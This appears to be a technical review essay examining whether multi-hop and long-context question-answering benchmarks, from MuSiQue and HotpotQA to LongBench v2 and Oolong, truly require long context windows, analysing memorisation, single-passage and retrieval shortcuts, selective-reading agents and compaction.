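The gold paragraphs for a three-step question total about 470 wordpieces, which would fit in BERT's 512-token window if a separate step had already selected them. In the original layout they are usually too far apart to fit. If the order is random, both gold paragraphs of a two-step question fall within three consecutive paragraphs only about a fifth of the time. But the paragraphs have no natural order, so this distance comes from the shuffle, and a search step can remove it.

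The most successful of the original models in the table splits the question into simple ones, answers the first and inserts that answer into the next, so it barely relies on connecting distant text. For the Billy Giles question, only the name of a place has to pass between steps, whether the two paragraphs are adjacent or a thousand pages apart. This is connected reasoning, because the first fact determines which second fact to look for, but the model doesn't need both facts in the same window.

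Padding the input with more paragraphs, as HELMET does with HotpotQA, makes the relevant ones harder to find but adds no reasoning steps. At 128,000 tokens, the input would contain roughly 800 paragraphs, but answering the Billy Giles question would still require finding only one place and one currency. With a question such as "Which of these 800 people was born first?", each added paragraph would provide another fact to compare.

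MuSiQue tested inputs of 10 and 20 paragraphs, which shows the effect of extra text on a small scale. Going from 10 to 20 paragraphs lowered Longformer's score from 54.1 to 42.3, while the single-paragraph model's score rose from 28.0 to 32.0. The extra text made the task much harder for a model that read all the paragraphs together, but not for one that couldn't connect information across them.

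Larger collections have a similar effect on systems that search. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) presents a system that breaks a question into smaller ones only when a search fails to answer it. The system was tested on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a third multi-hop dataset, first with pools of about 6,000 to 12,000 passages and then with the full collections, which hold up to 5.2 million. Average F1 fell from 69.3 to 64.0. The questions and their chains were the same, so the drop reflects harder searching. Even in the full collections, the system could follow chains while working from only a few passages at a time.

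### Recall as a new shortcut

Models from 2025 score far higher on MuSiQue than models from 2022, though the published figures are not always comparable. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) reports an F1 of 74.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 63.7 for GPT-4o. People scored 78.0, but they had to work with all 20 paragraphs. The models were almost certainly given only the gold paragraphs, because the paper reports the same Gemini score for that setting. On the full collection of 139,416 passages, the *Hi-Q* system scored 59.3 with Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open model.

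These scores also partly reflect what the models already know. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5 the questions without any text, it scored an F1 of 37.6 on MuSiQue. GPT-4o-mini scored 21.7 on MuSiQue and 39.7 on HotpotQA. The question-only model from 2022 scored 4.6. GPT-5 with no paragraphs did better than the 2022 model that was given one paragraph, although the two figures come from different samples of questions.

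MuSiQue's filter ensures that the second step needs the answer to the first, but it was not designed to ensure that this answer comes from the text. A model that remembers where Billy Giles died only has to find the currency used there, so the two-step question becomes a one-step question. Kim and colleagues saw this happen with GPT-5, which often rewrote the smaller questions using linking names that the search had never returned.

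Recall also complicates the DiRe test. A model that recalls the first fact from training and uses it to find the second has connected them, but it can do so with one gold paragraph missing, so the test counts its answer as disconnected. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in 2020, when models could recall much less. A high DiRe score for a current model might mean that it answers without connecting facts, or that it recalls many of them from training.

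One remedy is to invent the facts. Yun and colleagues kept MuSiQue's questions but replaced every link in each reasoning chain with an invented one, and had a language model rewrite the gold paragraphs to match. Given no text, Gemini 2.5 Pro then got none of the answers exactly right. Given the rewritten paragraphs, it had an exact match score of 50.9, compared with 59.1 for the real ones.

The eight-point loss could come from memory, which helps with real facts and may interfere with invented ones. Some of it could also come from mistakes the language model made when it rewrote the passages. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the new passages may contain stylistic clues that models can exploit, which would raise scores.

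They then added false chains that branch off from the true one at each step. Gemini's score fell further, to 47.7 in one of their tables and 44.3 in another. This is the strictest of these tests of connected reasoning, but also one of the shortest. Their method gives a two-step question at most five short paragraphs and a four-step question at most fourteen, fewer than in MuSiQue itself.

Another remedy is to discard questions that models can answer from memory. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for long inputs, tested three models on all 1,604 of its questions without any documents and flagged each question that at least two models answered correctly. Its evaluation set has 1,414 questions. Because the filter relies on only those three models, a newer model may still answer some of the remaining questions from memory.

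## Can newer long-context benchmarks be answered without the document, or from one passage?

Some well-known benchmarks largely can be. In a 2025 audit, GPT-4o correctly judged 80% of a sample of true-or-false claims about novels without the text. On another set of questions about novels, it did about as well with one well-chosen passage as with twenty. Both shortcuts work less well on benchmarks whose designers screened out easy questions. But models often score close to chance on those benchmarks, so it is hard to tell what the questions require.

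### HotpotQA in longer inputs

HotpotQA's question and ten paragraphs fill about 1% of a 128,000-token window. Designers of newer benchmarks kept the questions and lengthened the input.

In *LongBench*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) took 200 HotpotQA questions and replaced the original paragraphs with the complete Wikipedia passages that contain them. They put in the supporting passages, added distracting ones up to a maximum length and shuffled them all, producing inputs that average 9,151 words. They lengthened MuSiQue in the same way.

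Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) built *RULER*, a suite of 13 synthetic tests, most of which use made-up material such as a number hidden among essays. For the test based on HotpotQA, they inserted the gold paragraphs among others drawn at random from the same dataset, at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

HELMET's distractors are harder to rule out. Yen and colleagues split Wikipedia into 100-word passages and used a search model to find those that best match each question, leaving out any that contain the answer. For the bonobo question, a random paragraph might describe a footballer, which a model can easily dismiss, but a search is more likely to return passages about other reserves and other apes.

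Padding makes the single-paragraph shortcut less reliable but doesn't remove it. The single-paragraph model from Min and colleagues still scored 53 with 500 distractors.

Adding more padding does not stop a model from answering from memory. As Hsieh and colleagues lengthened the question-answering inputs, the scores of Yi-34B, an open model with a 200,000-token window, fell towards its score with no text. Some of its answers at long lengths matched the ones it gave without the text. Hsieh and colleagues list RULER as a benchmark that depends little on what a model already knows, which is true of the tasks that involve finding hidden numbers but not of HotpotQA. GPT-4o can give the exact answer to 41% of HotpotQA questions with no text, so the lowest plausible score for such a model on this task is far above zero.

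LongBench's first results give mixed evidence on whether its version of HotpotQA needs a long window. Llama2-7B-chat, with a 4,000-token window, scored an F1 of 25.4, and Vicuna-7B, with a 16,000-token window, scored 25.3. An input of 9,151 words is roughly 12,000 tokens, so Llama2 received about a third of the text and still scored as well as Vicuna. But the long-window version of ChatGLM2-6B scored 45.1, against 22.4 for the ordinary version, though its extra training on long text may account for some of that gain. Bai and colleagues remark that models can often answer questions of this kind from local information, and that summaries require more of the whole text.

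### What a search for 2,048 tokens can do

In *GSM-Infinite*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-70B, an open model with a 128,000-token window, either the whole input or only 2,048 tokens retrieved from it. One retrieval system searched once, ranking chunks of the input by similarity to the question. The other let the model write new queries for up to ten rounds, but in each round the model received only the latest results and its own text so far.

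Three of the tested benchmarks include HotpotQA questions. One of them, LOFT, requires a model to search a very large collection for the passages relevant to a question. The table gives the scores on the HotpotQA questions.

| Benchmark and input length (tokens) | Whole input | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 8,000 | 74 | 86 | 68 |
| RULER, 32,000 | 66 | 74 | 64 |
| RULER, 64,000 | 62 | 74 | 56 |
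| LOFT, 128,000 | 37 | 45.5 | 29 |
| LongBench, under 4,000 | 58.9 | 65.0 | 61.9 |
| LongBench, 4,000 to 8,000 | 71.2 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| LongBench, over 8,000 | 76.4 | 63.1 | 55.9 |

On RULER and LOFT, using only the results of a single search always scored higher than using the whole input, and at 64,000 tokens those results were only about 3% of the text. The RULER scores are all even numbers, which suggests 50 questions per length, so a gap of 12 points would be about six questions. The gap is similar at all three lengths, though, so it is probably not just chance.

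LongBench gives the opposite result once inputs exceed 4,000 tokens. Its distractors are longer and often come from the same search that HotpotQA's creators used, so they may be harder to separate from the gold text by similarity search than RULER's random paragraphs are. The score with the whole input also rises with length, although padding should make a question harder, so the short and long groups probably contain questions of different difficulty.

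Repeated searches did worse than a single search in every row, which is odd for questions meant to need two steps. This may be because the model loses the first passage when it receives the second.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that retrieval generally matches the long-window model on these benchmarks, and that the benchmarks are therefore too simple or padded with text that is too easy to recognise. Their LOFT results support this, since retrieving text with a single search scored higher than giving the model the whole input on 10 of the 12 datasets and tied on another. Most of RULER's hidden-number tests support it too.

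The conclusion is too strong for LongBench. On inputs over 8,000 tokens, Llama with the whole input beat both search systems on 10 of the 13 tasks reported. When the task was to count the distinct passages in an input, it scored 32, while the search systems scored 0 and 6. On one of the three tasks it lost, sorting questions into types, it scored 12 while both search systems scored above 50. Llama's low score reflects how badly it handled a long input more than what the task requires, since the search systems did fairly well with only a small part of the text.

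RULER has one task that a search cannot do. The model receives a long list of words and must return the ten most common, which appear 30 times each while every other word appears three times. No small part of the list shows which words are common. With 32,000 tokens, Llama scored 95.2 from the whole list, and the search systems scored 5.2 and 7.6. At 64,000 tokens, Llama's score fell to 6.2, so the task no longer distinguished a model that received the whole list from one that received 3% of it.

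A similar-looking task needs much less text. The model must return the three most frequent words from a list in which frequency drops steeply with rank. One search scored 92 at 32,000 tokens, compared with 97.3 for the whole list. With RULER's usual setting, the word of rank k makes up about 1/(1.64k²) of the list. The top word is noise, so the targets have ranks 2 to 4. In any 500 words from the list, they should appear about 76, 34 and 19 times, and the next word about 12 times, so a short sample is usually enough to identify the right three. Hsieh and colleagues designed both tasks to require combining information from the whole input, but only the first does.

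### An audit of benchmarks about novels

A novel's plot spreads over hundreds of pages, so questions about novels might seem safer than padded HotpotQA. Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PRELUDE*, checked four such benchmarks alongside their own, with about 100 questions from each:

- **InfiniteBench** has four-choice questions about novels in which the creators replaced the names.
- **DetectiveQA** has four-choice questions about detective novels.
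- **NarrativeQA** has questions about books that the model answers in its own words.
- **NoCha** has claims about novels that the model must label true or false. Its creators used recently published books so that models would not know them.
- **PRELUDE** presents an invented backstory for a character and asks whether it is consistent with the book. One backstory has Eustace Scrubb, from *The Chronicles of Narnia*, born in London, but the novel has him born in Cambridge. Another gives Faria, in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, a training in Indian toxicology that he never shows any sign of in the story.

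To measure memorisation, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer with no text. They then worked out how much of the range between guessing and human performance was still open:

room left = (human score − no-text score) / (human score − guessing score)

To measure dependence on several passages, they searched each book with the question and the correct answer together and kept the 20 best matches. GPT-4o answered from all 20. It then picked the one passage that gave the best support and answered again from that alone. The measure is the share of the benefit that disappears:

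dependence = (score with 20 − score with one) / (score with 20 − guessing score)

A value of 0% means that one passage was as good as twenty, and 100% means that one passage left the model guessing.

| | InfiniteBench | DetectiveQA | NarrativeQA | NoCha (public set) | PRELUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 7.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| People | 100 | 94.0 | 64.3 | 97.0 | 82.0 |
| No text | 77.0 | 50.5 | 36.1 | 80.2 | 56.0 |
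| Best single passage | 84.0 | 55.2 | 32.9 | 57.4 | 53.0 |
| Twenty passages | 85.0 | 73.3 | 35.9 | 73.8 | 59.0 |
| Room left (%) | 30.7 | 63.1 | 49.3 | 35.8 | 81.3 |
| Dependence (%) | 1.7 | 37.4 | 10.6 | 68.9 | 66.7 |

The human score for InfiniteBench is an assumption, based on its creators' statement that people do almost perfectly.

InfiniteBench does worst on both measures. GPT-4o answered 77% of the sample with no text, and with the best single passage it scored within a point of what it scored with twenty. Replacing the names evidently did not make the novels necessary for answering the questions. Some of the 77% may come from the answer options instead of memory, because a model can rule out implausible ones, as Chen and Durrett found with WikiHop. The audit can't separate the effect of the options from that of memory.

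On NarrativeQA, GPT-4o scored about the same with no text as with twenty passages. People scored 28 points higher, so a better model could still improve a lot, but these results don't show whether it would have to combine passages to do so. HELMET includes both NarrativeQA and InfiniteBench's multiple-choice questions, so a high score on either part is hard to interpret without a no-text score for comparison.

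On NoCha's public set, GPT-4o scored 80.2 without the book and 73.8 with twenty passages from it. Models may know less about the rest of the benchmark. The creators' precaution works only until a model trains on the books or on discussions of them. NoCha has the highest dependence score of the five benchmarks, so it may be a good test of combining evidence for a model that doesn't already know the answers.

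Of these benchmarks, DetectiveQA has the most convincing results for a test of long-range reasoning. The best single passage added fewer than five points to the no-text score, while twenty passages added about 23.

Yu and colleagues also compared original passages with summaries, using inputs of at most 10,000 tokens. Scores were higher with summaries on NoCha (73.8 against 68.3) and on NarrativeQA (27.1 against 23.9). Questions on which summaries work better are mostly about the main events, so a model can probably answer them without closely reading distant details.

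### How far to trust the audit

Yu and colleagues made PRELUDE, one of the five benchmarks, and also chose the criteria. PRELUDE ranks first on one measure and a close second on the other. The raw scores are more useful than the ratios, and other researchers could check the scores by repeating the tests.

The samples are also small. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 3.6 points for a score near 85 and about 5 for a score near 55. The near-tie on InfiniteBench is still informative, because a large advantage for twenty passages would very probably have shown up. PRELUDE's 66.7% is much weaker evidence. GPT-4o scored 53 with one passage and 59 with twenty, and guessing scores 50, so the 66.7% is a six-point gain divided by a nine-point margin over guessing. A difference of six questions in 100 could easily be chance.

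The dependence measure also assumes that twenty passages contain enough evidence to answer. That assumption is doubtful on PRELUDE, where GPT-4o with twenty passages did little better than guessing. The passages may not have contained the evidence, or the model may have failed to use it.

Searching with the correct answer is reasonable for testing whether one passage could be enough, but it overstates what a real system would score, because a real system doesn't have the answer. It also helps more on some questions than others. A murderer's name leads a search to the right page, but the word "false" gives almost no clue to which page refutes a claim. NoCha and PRELUDE both have only two possible answers, so poorer passages may explain part of their high dependence scores.

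GPT-4o's 56 on PRELUDE also underestimates what a model can do without the book. On a subset of 100 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 68.7% correctly with no text and 63.3% with about 20,000 tokens of retrieved text. People scored 82%. When the researchers also checked the reasoning, only 43% of Gemini's no-text answers were right for valid reasons, compared with 79% for people, a difference that scoring only the final label would not show.

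Yu and colleagues also report that 88% of PRELUDE's examples require evidence from more than one place in the book. That figure seems to count all 795 examples except the 94 backstories that a single detail contradicts. It includes all 434 consistent backstories, on the reasoning that confirming one means checking it against the character's whole story. But a model can skip that check and answer "consistent" whenever it notices nothing wrong. Among the 361 contradictory backstories, where a reader has to find something, 74% require evidence from more than one place.

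### How LongBench v2 screens its questions

Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) tried to keep easy questions out of *LongBench v2* from the start. The benchmark has 503 four-choice questions on documents of 8,000 to 2 million words, including novels, financial reports, code and long tables. Annotators uploaded documents they had read and wrote questions about them. Their instructions ruled out simple look-ups, large counting tasks, questions that need specialist knowledge and deliberately tricky questions.

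Three fast models with 128,000-token windows then tried each question, and if all three answered correctly, the annotator had to revise it. Next, an expert tried the question using search tools. If the expert answered correctly within three minutes, the annotator also had to revise it. The team dropped a question after more than five revisions. Annotators earned extra for longer documents and harder questions.

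The three-minute rule is a sensible way to exclude extractive questions, whose answers appear directly in the text, because people can find such answers quickly by searching. It doesn't ensure that the evidence is spread out. A question about one dense paragraph of a contract could take ten minutes to answer even if the paragraph fits in a 512-token window. Annotators had to supply the evidence for each answer, so it should be possible to check the spread more directly by measuring how far apart the pieces are.

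The model check also catches some questions that a model can answer from memory, since a model that knows the answer will usually give it with the document too. But small models know less than large ones, so a check that uses small models can miss questions that larger models can answer from memory. Bai and colleagues removed the documents to test whether models could still answer.

| Model | With document | Without document |
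|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.1 | 33.1 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 44.3 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.4 | 30.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 30.2 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0 | 25.8 |

Guessing scores 25, so most of these models did little better than chance without the document. That is a much better result for the benchmark than InfiniteBench's 77. The exception is GPT-4o, the strongest model in the table, partly because of its score on questions about single documents. It got 40.0% of those right without the document and 48.6% with it, a difference of about 15 questions out of 175. On questions about tables and other structured data, the document raised its score from 18.2% to 51.5%.

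The evidence on retrieval is less clear. Zhou and colleagues also ran their two search systems on LongBench v2, and the percentages in their breakdown imply that they used 100 of the questions. Llama-3.1-70B got 30 right with the whole input, 25 with one search and 33 with repeated searches. Guessing would get 25 right on average, and the standard error is more than four points, so Llama could hardly do the task in any of the three settings. These results therefore don't show that 2,048 tokens are enough.

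Bai and colleagues gave stronger models between 4 and 256 retrieved chunks of 512 tokens. Qwen2.5-72B scored 4.1 points higher with 32,000 retrieved tokens than with a full 128,000-token input, and GLM-4-Plus also did better with 32,000. GPT-4o's best score with retrieval, at 128,000 tokens, was 0.6 points below its score without retrieval. Bai and colleagues conclude that retrieval alone cannot solve the benchmark. The GPT-4o result supports this, but the other two models did at least as well with a quarter of the tokens, which raises the question of how much a model gains by reading selectively.

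People scored 53.7% with a 15-minute limit, and the best model of 2024, o1-preview, scored 57.7%. The human score is a weak upper bound because some of the documents take hours to read.

### Tests in use in 2026

Yen and colleagues surveyed the long-input tests reported for 12 models and methods up to 2024. Eleven were evaluated on synthetic tests, usually finding a fact hidden in a long text. For GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2, the survey lists no other kind of long-input test. Models can't answer these tests from memory, because the hidden facts are invented, but most of the tests need only one short passage.

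OpenAI has since released two harder synthetic tests. In MRCR, a model has to pick out the right one of several similar items in a long input, and in GraphWalks it has to trace paths through a long list of links between points. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined both with LongBench v2 and six other tests and evaluated 26 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It left out RULER's two word-counting tasks because the leading models had nearly perfect scores on them, only about a year after Llama-3.1-70B had failed one of them at 64,000 tokens.

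ATLAS averages LongBench v2 with AA-LCR, a set of 100 questions that each require analysis across several documents, for one of the three parts of its overall score. Models still score differently on this part. Kimi-Linear-48B, an open model, scored 29.4 on it and came 24th of 26 overall, but would have come 18th without it. The no-document scores from 2024 don't carry over to these models, which have trained on more recent text and may have read more of the documents, or even the questions, since the benchmark is public.

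Padded questions are also still in use. The question-answering part of ATLAS draws on LOFT and HELMET, which both include HotpotQA. The model has to list the labels of the relevant passages and gets no credit if it misses one, so finding only the paragraph with the answer is not enough. However, a model can still find two passages without using one to look for the other.

The task is far from solved at the largest sizes. GPT-5.2 averaged 74.9 on it over lengths up to 128,000 tokens, but 30.5 over lengths up to 1 million. Its score on a test of learning from examples in the input stayed very high, at 98.0 for lengths up to 1 million. Padding therefore still measures an ability that models lack, finding a few short passages in a very large input.

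Some benchmark designers now label each question by how much of the text it needs. *LongBench Pro* (2026) does this for 1,500 English and Chinese samples of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, drawn from naturally occurring text. In its tests of 46 models, the context length a model could use effectively was typically shorter than its developers claimed. The labels let researchers score the questions that need the full text separately, but they depend on the designers' judgement, and InfiniteBench's designers also expected their questions to need the book.

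## Does a long document require a long context window?

For most of the benchmarks in use, a long document doesn't require a long context window. A model can answer a question that depends on text at both ends of a document without having both ends in its window at once. In the town council minutes, a model with a 512-token window could search for the bridge vote, note who voted, and then look up each name in the list of interests.

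Even when a question requires information from distant parts of a document, whether a model must hold the whole document at once depends on how the model works and what tools it has. A good score from a long-window model does not by itself show that the questions require distant text or that answering them requires a long window. Researchers have therefore begun to give short-window models the same questions along with tools for searching the text.

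### Reading with search commands

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, stored each benchmark input as text files and let Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT 5.6 Sol explore them with command-line tools. One command finds every line containing a given word, and another returns a passage of at most 8,000 characters. They also used compaction: when the conversation reached a set length, often 12,000 tokens, the model summarized its task, findings and next steps, and a new conversation started from that summary.

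Their motive was cost, since generating a token on three open models cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

One LongBench v2 question asks for a translation of a sentence in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, and supplies a grammar of about a million characters. The model searched the grammar for a word from the sentence, then read a 36-line passage located through that search.

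The table gives results for the tightest limit tested on each benchmark, which was 48,000 tokens for the needle test and 16,000 for the others. LOONG has 1,600 questions, each about several complete financial reports, legal cases or research papers. Counting-Stars scatters 32 marked numbers through a long text, and BABILong hides the facts needed to solve simple reasoning puzzles inside books.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, baseline | Opus 4.5, selective | GPT 5.6 Sol, baseline | GPT 5.6 Sol, selective |
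|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG (average score) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle in a haystack | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER (recall) | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars (exact match) | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

Across all the limits Belcak and colleagues tried, the change from the baseline ranged from −0.4 to +40.0 points for Opus 4.5 and from +1.0 to +30.9 for GPT 5.6 Sol. On LongBench v2 and LOONG, most conversations stayed within a similar range of lengths regardless of document length. They infer that these questions need little information. This fits the earlier finding that a few retrieved passages often do as well as the whole input.

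### What the baselines had to work with

Belcak and colleagues describe the baseline as a model that receives the entire input, but some of the largest gains come from inputs that Opus 4.5 could not hold. Its window is 200,000 tokens, and they ran RULER at 256,000 and 500,000. GPT 5.6 Sol has a window of about a million tokens and gained nearly as much on RULER, so overflow does not fully explain the gains. The selective reader could also run programs, and RULER includes word-counting tasks that a one-line script can solve perfectly.

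On LongBench v2, the baseline probably did not receive the full documents, which average about 188,000 tokens according to *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The token counts from Belcak and colleagues imply that the Opus baseline took in only about 35,000 tokens of new text per question, and that most of its input was repeated from earlier turns. The baseline seems to have searched the files too, but kept its whole history. If so, the close scores of 68.0 and 67.6 show that compaction did little harm, but they don't show how selective reading compares with full reading.

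LOONG is a better test because its baseline read about 170,000 tokens per question. Selective reading raised the share of perfect answers from 38.9% to 53.4% for Opus 4.5 and from 44.4% to 51.9% for GPT 5.6 Sol. With 1,600 questions, gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

But the Opus baseline wrote only about 200 tokens per question on LOONG, while the selective reader wrote about 4,200, so some of the gain may come from working on the problem for longer. A fairer baseline would have the full text, the same tools and the same output budget.

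AA-LCR has only 100 questions, so GPT 5.6 Sol's one-point gain comes from a single question. Opus 4.5 gained 19 points and drew level with GPT 5.6 Sol. The model with the weaker baseline also gained more on LOONG. Selective reading may therefore partly make up for a model's difficulty with long inputs, which would explain why it helps on questions whose answers are already in the full text.

The largest reported cost savings, up to 233-fold, assume that providers would charge less for short context windows. At actual prices, selective reading cut the cost of running LOONG with Opus 4.5 from about $1,368 to $502, but made LongBench v2 slightly more expensive to run with GPT 5.6 Sol.

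### When nearly every line counts

Search can help answer the questions in all seven benchmarks, apart from a few counting tasks. Belcak and colleagues accept that other tasks may benefit from a long context. The obvious candidates are tasks with a large scope, where the answer depends on most of the text.

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind. Each input in its synthetic part joins short texts from one of ten classification datasets. Each text comes with a user and a date, but without its label. The questions are about which label is most common, how many texts have a given label, or how the labels changed after some date.

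One of the ten datasets is IMDB. A 128,000-token input holds about 320 film reviews. Each review is short, but the model is asked how many are positive, so the answer depends on the whole input.

The other part uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons. Models must answer questions such as how many dice rolls an episode contains, and the correct answers come from statistics that fans compiled by hand. What a model remembers about the show is little help, since the best run by any of three leading models got only 6 of 100 questions right when given just the episode numbers.

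Scores fall steeply as the input gets longer. On the synthetic part, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.9 at 8,000 tokens to 62.4 at 128,000, and GPT-5's fell from 85.6 to 46.4. On the transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 64.7 at 55,000 tokens to 54.1 at 175,000.

It would be easy to read these falls as a failure to use distant text, but several other things contribute:

- **Scoring.** A numerical answer earns 0.75 to the power of its error. If 160 reviews are positive and the model says 150, it gets 0.06 of a point, although it was only about 6% out. The same percentage error costs more as the counts grow.
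- **Tallying.** When Bertsch and colleagues put the correct label beside every text, four models gained between 0.8 and 10.9 points. Most of the difficulty was therefore in picking out and adding up the labels, which a program does easily.
- **Unfinished answers.** At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of room while reasoning on 64% of the synthetic questions and returned nothing. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of them, while GPT-5 attempted 83%.

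### Reading every line in pieces

A task can depend on every line of a document without requiring a model to process all the lines at once. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a system could label each text in the synthetic part with a separate model call and then add up the labels. They defend the benchmark by arguing that ordinary users paste in a large block of text and ask a question about it.

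Cao and colleagues compared several ways of reading with GPT-5 on 200 questions from each benchmark. The coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, could search the files and write programs but had no similarity search.

| Method | Oolong, synthetic | Oolong, transcripts | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One similarity search | 45.53 | 13.38 | 50.50 |
| Repeated similarity searches | 31.39 | 19.06 | 59.00 |
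| Full input | 59.22 | 22.45 | 61.00 |
| Coding agent | 71.75 | 33.73 | 61.50 |

The full-input method beat both kinds of search on all three benchmarks, so reading widely helps on these tasks. But the model read inputs longer than 200,000 tokens in overlapping windows and then combined its partial answers. The synthetic inputs average 536,000 tokens, so many of the "full input" scores come from inputs the model read in pieces.

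The coding agent did best, but partly by using a shortcut. One question was which user had the most sentence pairs labelled as contradictions among 1,772 pairs. The agent wrote a script that treated words such as "not" and "never" as signs of a contradiction, then added patterns such as "only one". The script covered every line, but no language model judged the pairs individually.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested what happens when a model does judge the lines. They sorted tasks by how the amount of relevant text grows with the input. That amount stays constant when the task is to find a hidden fact, grows in proportion to the input for Oolong, and grows with the square of the input's length for questions about pairs of entries. In their system, GPT-5 writes programs that cut the text into pieces and can pass each piece to a smaller model, so GPT-5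 never loads the whole input.

| Method | Oolong, 131,000 tokens | Questions about pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, full input | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarising while reading | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Programs only | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Programs that also call a model on each piece | 56.5 | 58.0 |

On Oolong, programs alone did worse than reading everything, and programs that called a model did better. The eight-point gap between programs alone and reading everything is only about four of the 50 questions. The subset also asks about types of question, such as whether a question seeks a person or a place, and keywords may be a poorer guide to these than in the sample used by Cao and colleagues. The results for pairs are much clearer. GPT-5 scored almost nothing when it read those inputs directly, although they fit easily in its window.

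In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a main agent writes a script that starts many sub-agents, each with its own context window, tools and small share of the entries. On 199 synthetic Oolong questions, with inputs of up to 4 million tokens, GPT-5 scored 81.36 with this method, about ten points more than Codex with the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.77 overall and 76.7 on the 4-million-token inputs, which are far longer than any single context window. The 76.7 is based on about 15 questions.

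The synthetic part of Oolong is a good test of long-range use but a poor test of whether a model needs a long window. A model can do the task in pieces because each text reduces to one label, and the labels are short enough to add up. Models that work alone have not yet solved it. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER as largely saturated for leading models but the synthetic part of Oolong as not yet saturated.

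The transcripts are harder to handle this way because players discuss one spell over many turns, return to it later, and sometimes revise what happened, so a passage may make sense only in light of an earlier one. In *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026), a system that works through the text in several rounds raised GPT-5-mini's score from 14% to 38%, but it still got most questions wrong. Long context windows might be most useful on text like this, but weak results from every method are not evidence that they are.

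### One search is often not enough

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, found that models usually answered better from long inputs than from the results of a similarity search. Each of their 50 questions about news articles required two to four facts from different articles. A similarity search over 609 articles returned the ten passages closest to each question. Those passages included at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. The paper doesn't argue that long inputs should replace search altogether.

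GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered 60%, 48% and 44% of questions correctly from the search results. With whole articles they scored 86%, 82% and 78%. As Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison favours the long input, because it always contained the right articles among only 20 distractors, while the search had to cover the full collection.

A second test gave both methods the same 11 research papers. All five models scored higher with the long input, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly two to five of the 38 answerable questions. Each question identified its paper by an author's surname or a few words of the title. Passages cut from a paper usually contain neither, so it is hard for a search to find the right passage.

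These results seem to contradict those of Belcak and colleagues because the two studies tested different methods. Banerjee and colleagues searched once, using the question as the query, and did not test rewritten queries or searches that adapt to earlier results. The selective readers could look at what they had found and search again. The scores from Cao and colleagues fit both studies, since a single search scored lower than the full input on all three benchmarks and the coding agent matched or beat the full input.

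Searching again doesn't always help. Repeated similarity searches scored low on Oolong. Bertsch and colleagues also let GPT-5 use a search tool and code for up to five steps on the transcripts, and it scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read them directly.

### What has to stay in the window

A system with a short context window can answer questions about a long document only if its notes hold enough information or it can return to the text. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how short the notes can be when the system can't reread the text. Suppose one person reads a document and sends a message to another, who then receives a question and must answer it from the message alone. The smallest adequate summary is as long as the shortest message that keeps errors below a chosen rate. Results from communication complexity, the field that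 studies such messages, therefore apply directly to compaction, which replaces text with a summary.

Some questions can be answered only from a long summary of the text. In one experiment, researchers recorded 15,000 items in a conversation, had Anthropic's compaction service summarise it, and asked whether particular items had been on the list. The service had been told to expect such questions, but the error rate was close to that of random guessing. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing whether an item is in a set, had a much lower error rate at the same size as the summary.

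Belcak and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent records a long series of coin tosses and later has to recall one of them. Any fixed-size summary eventually loses some tosses, so they propose keeping the full record in a file that the agent can search. The problem then becomes finding the right line.

Rereading can be expensive and slow, though. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that writing a new 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history for each question would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes with Claude Fable 5.

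Compaction can also make a model lose track of a multi-step question. Each of the 824 questions in FRAMES requires combining facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. In the study by Belcak and colleagues, models searched for articles with or without compaction, so the two conditions differed mainly in how much history the models kept. Compaction lowered the score slightly at all four limits, by 1.3 to 3.7 points for Opus 4.5 and by 1.5 to 3.3 points for GPT 5.6 Sol.

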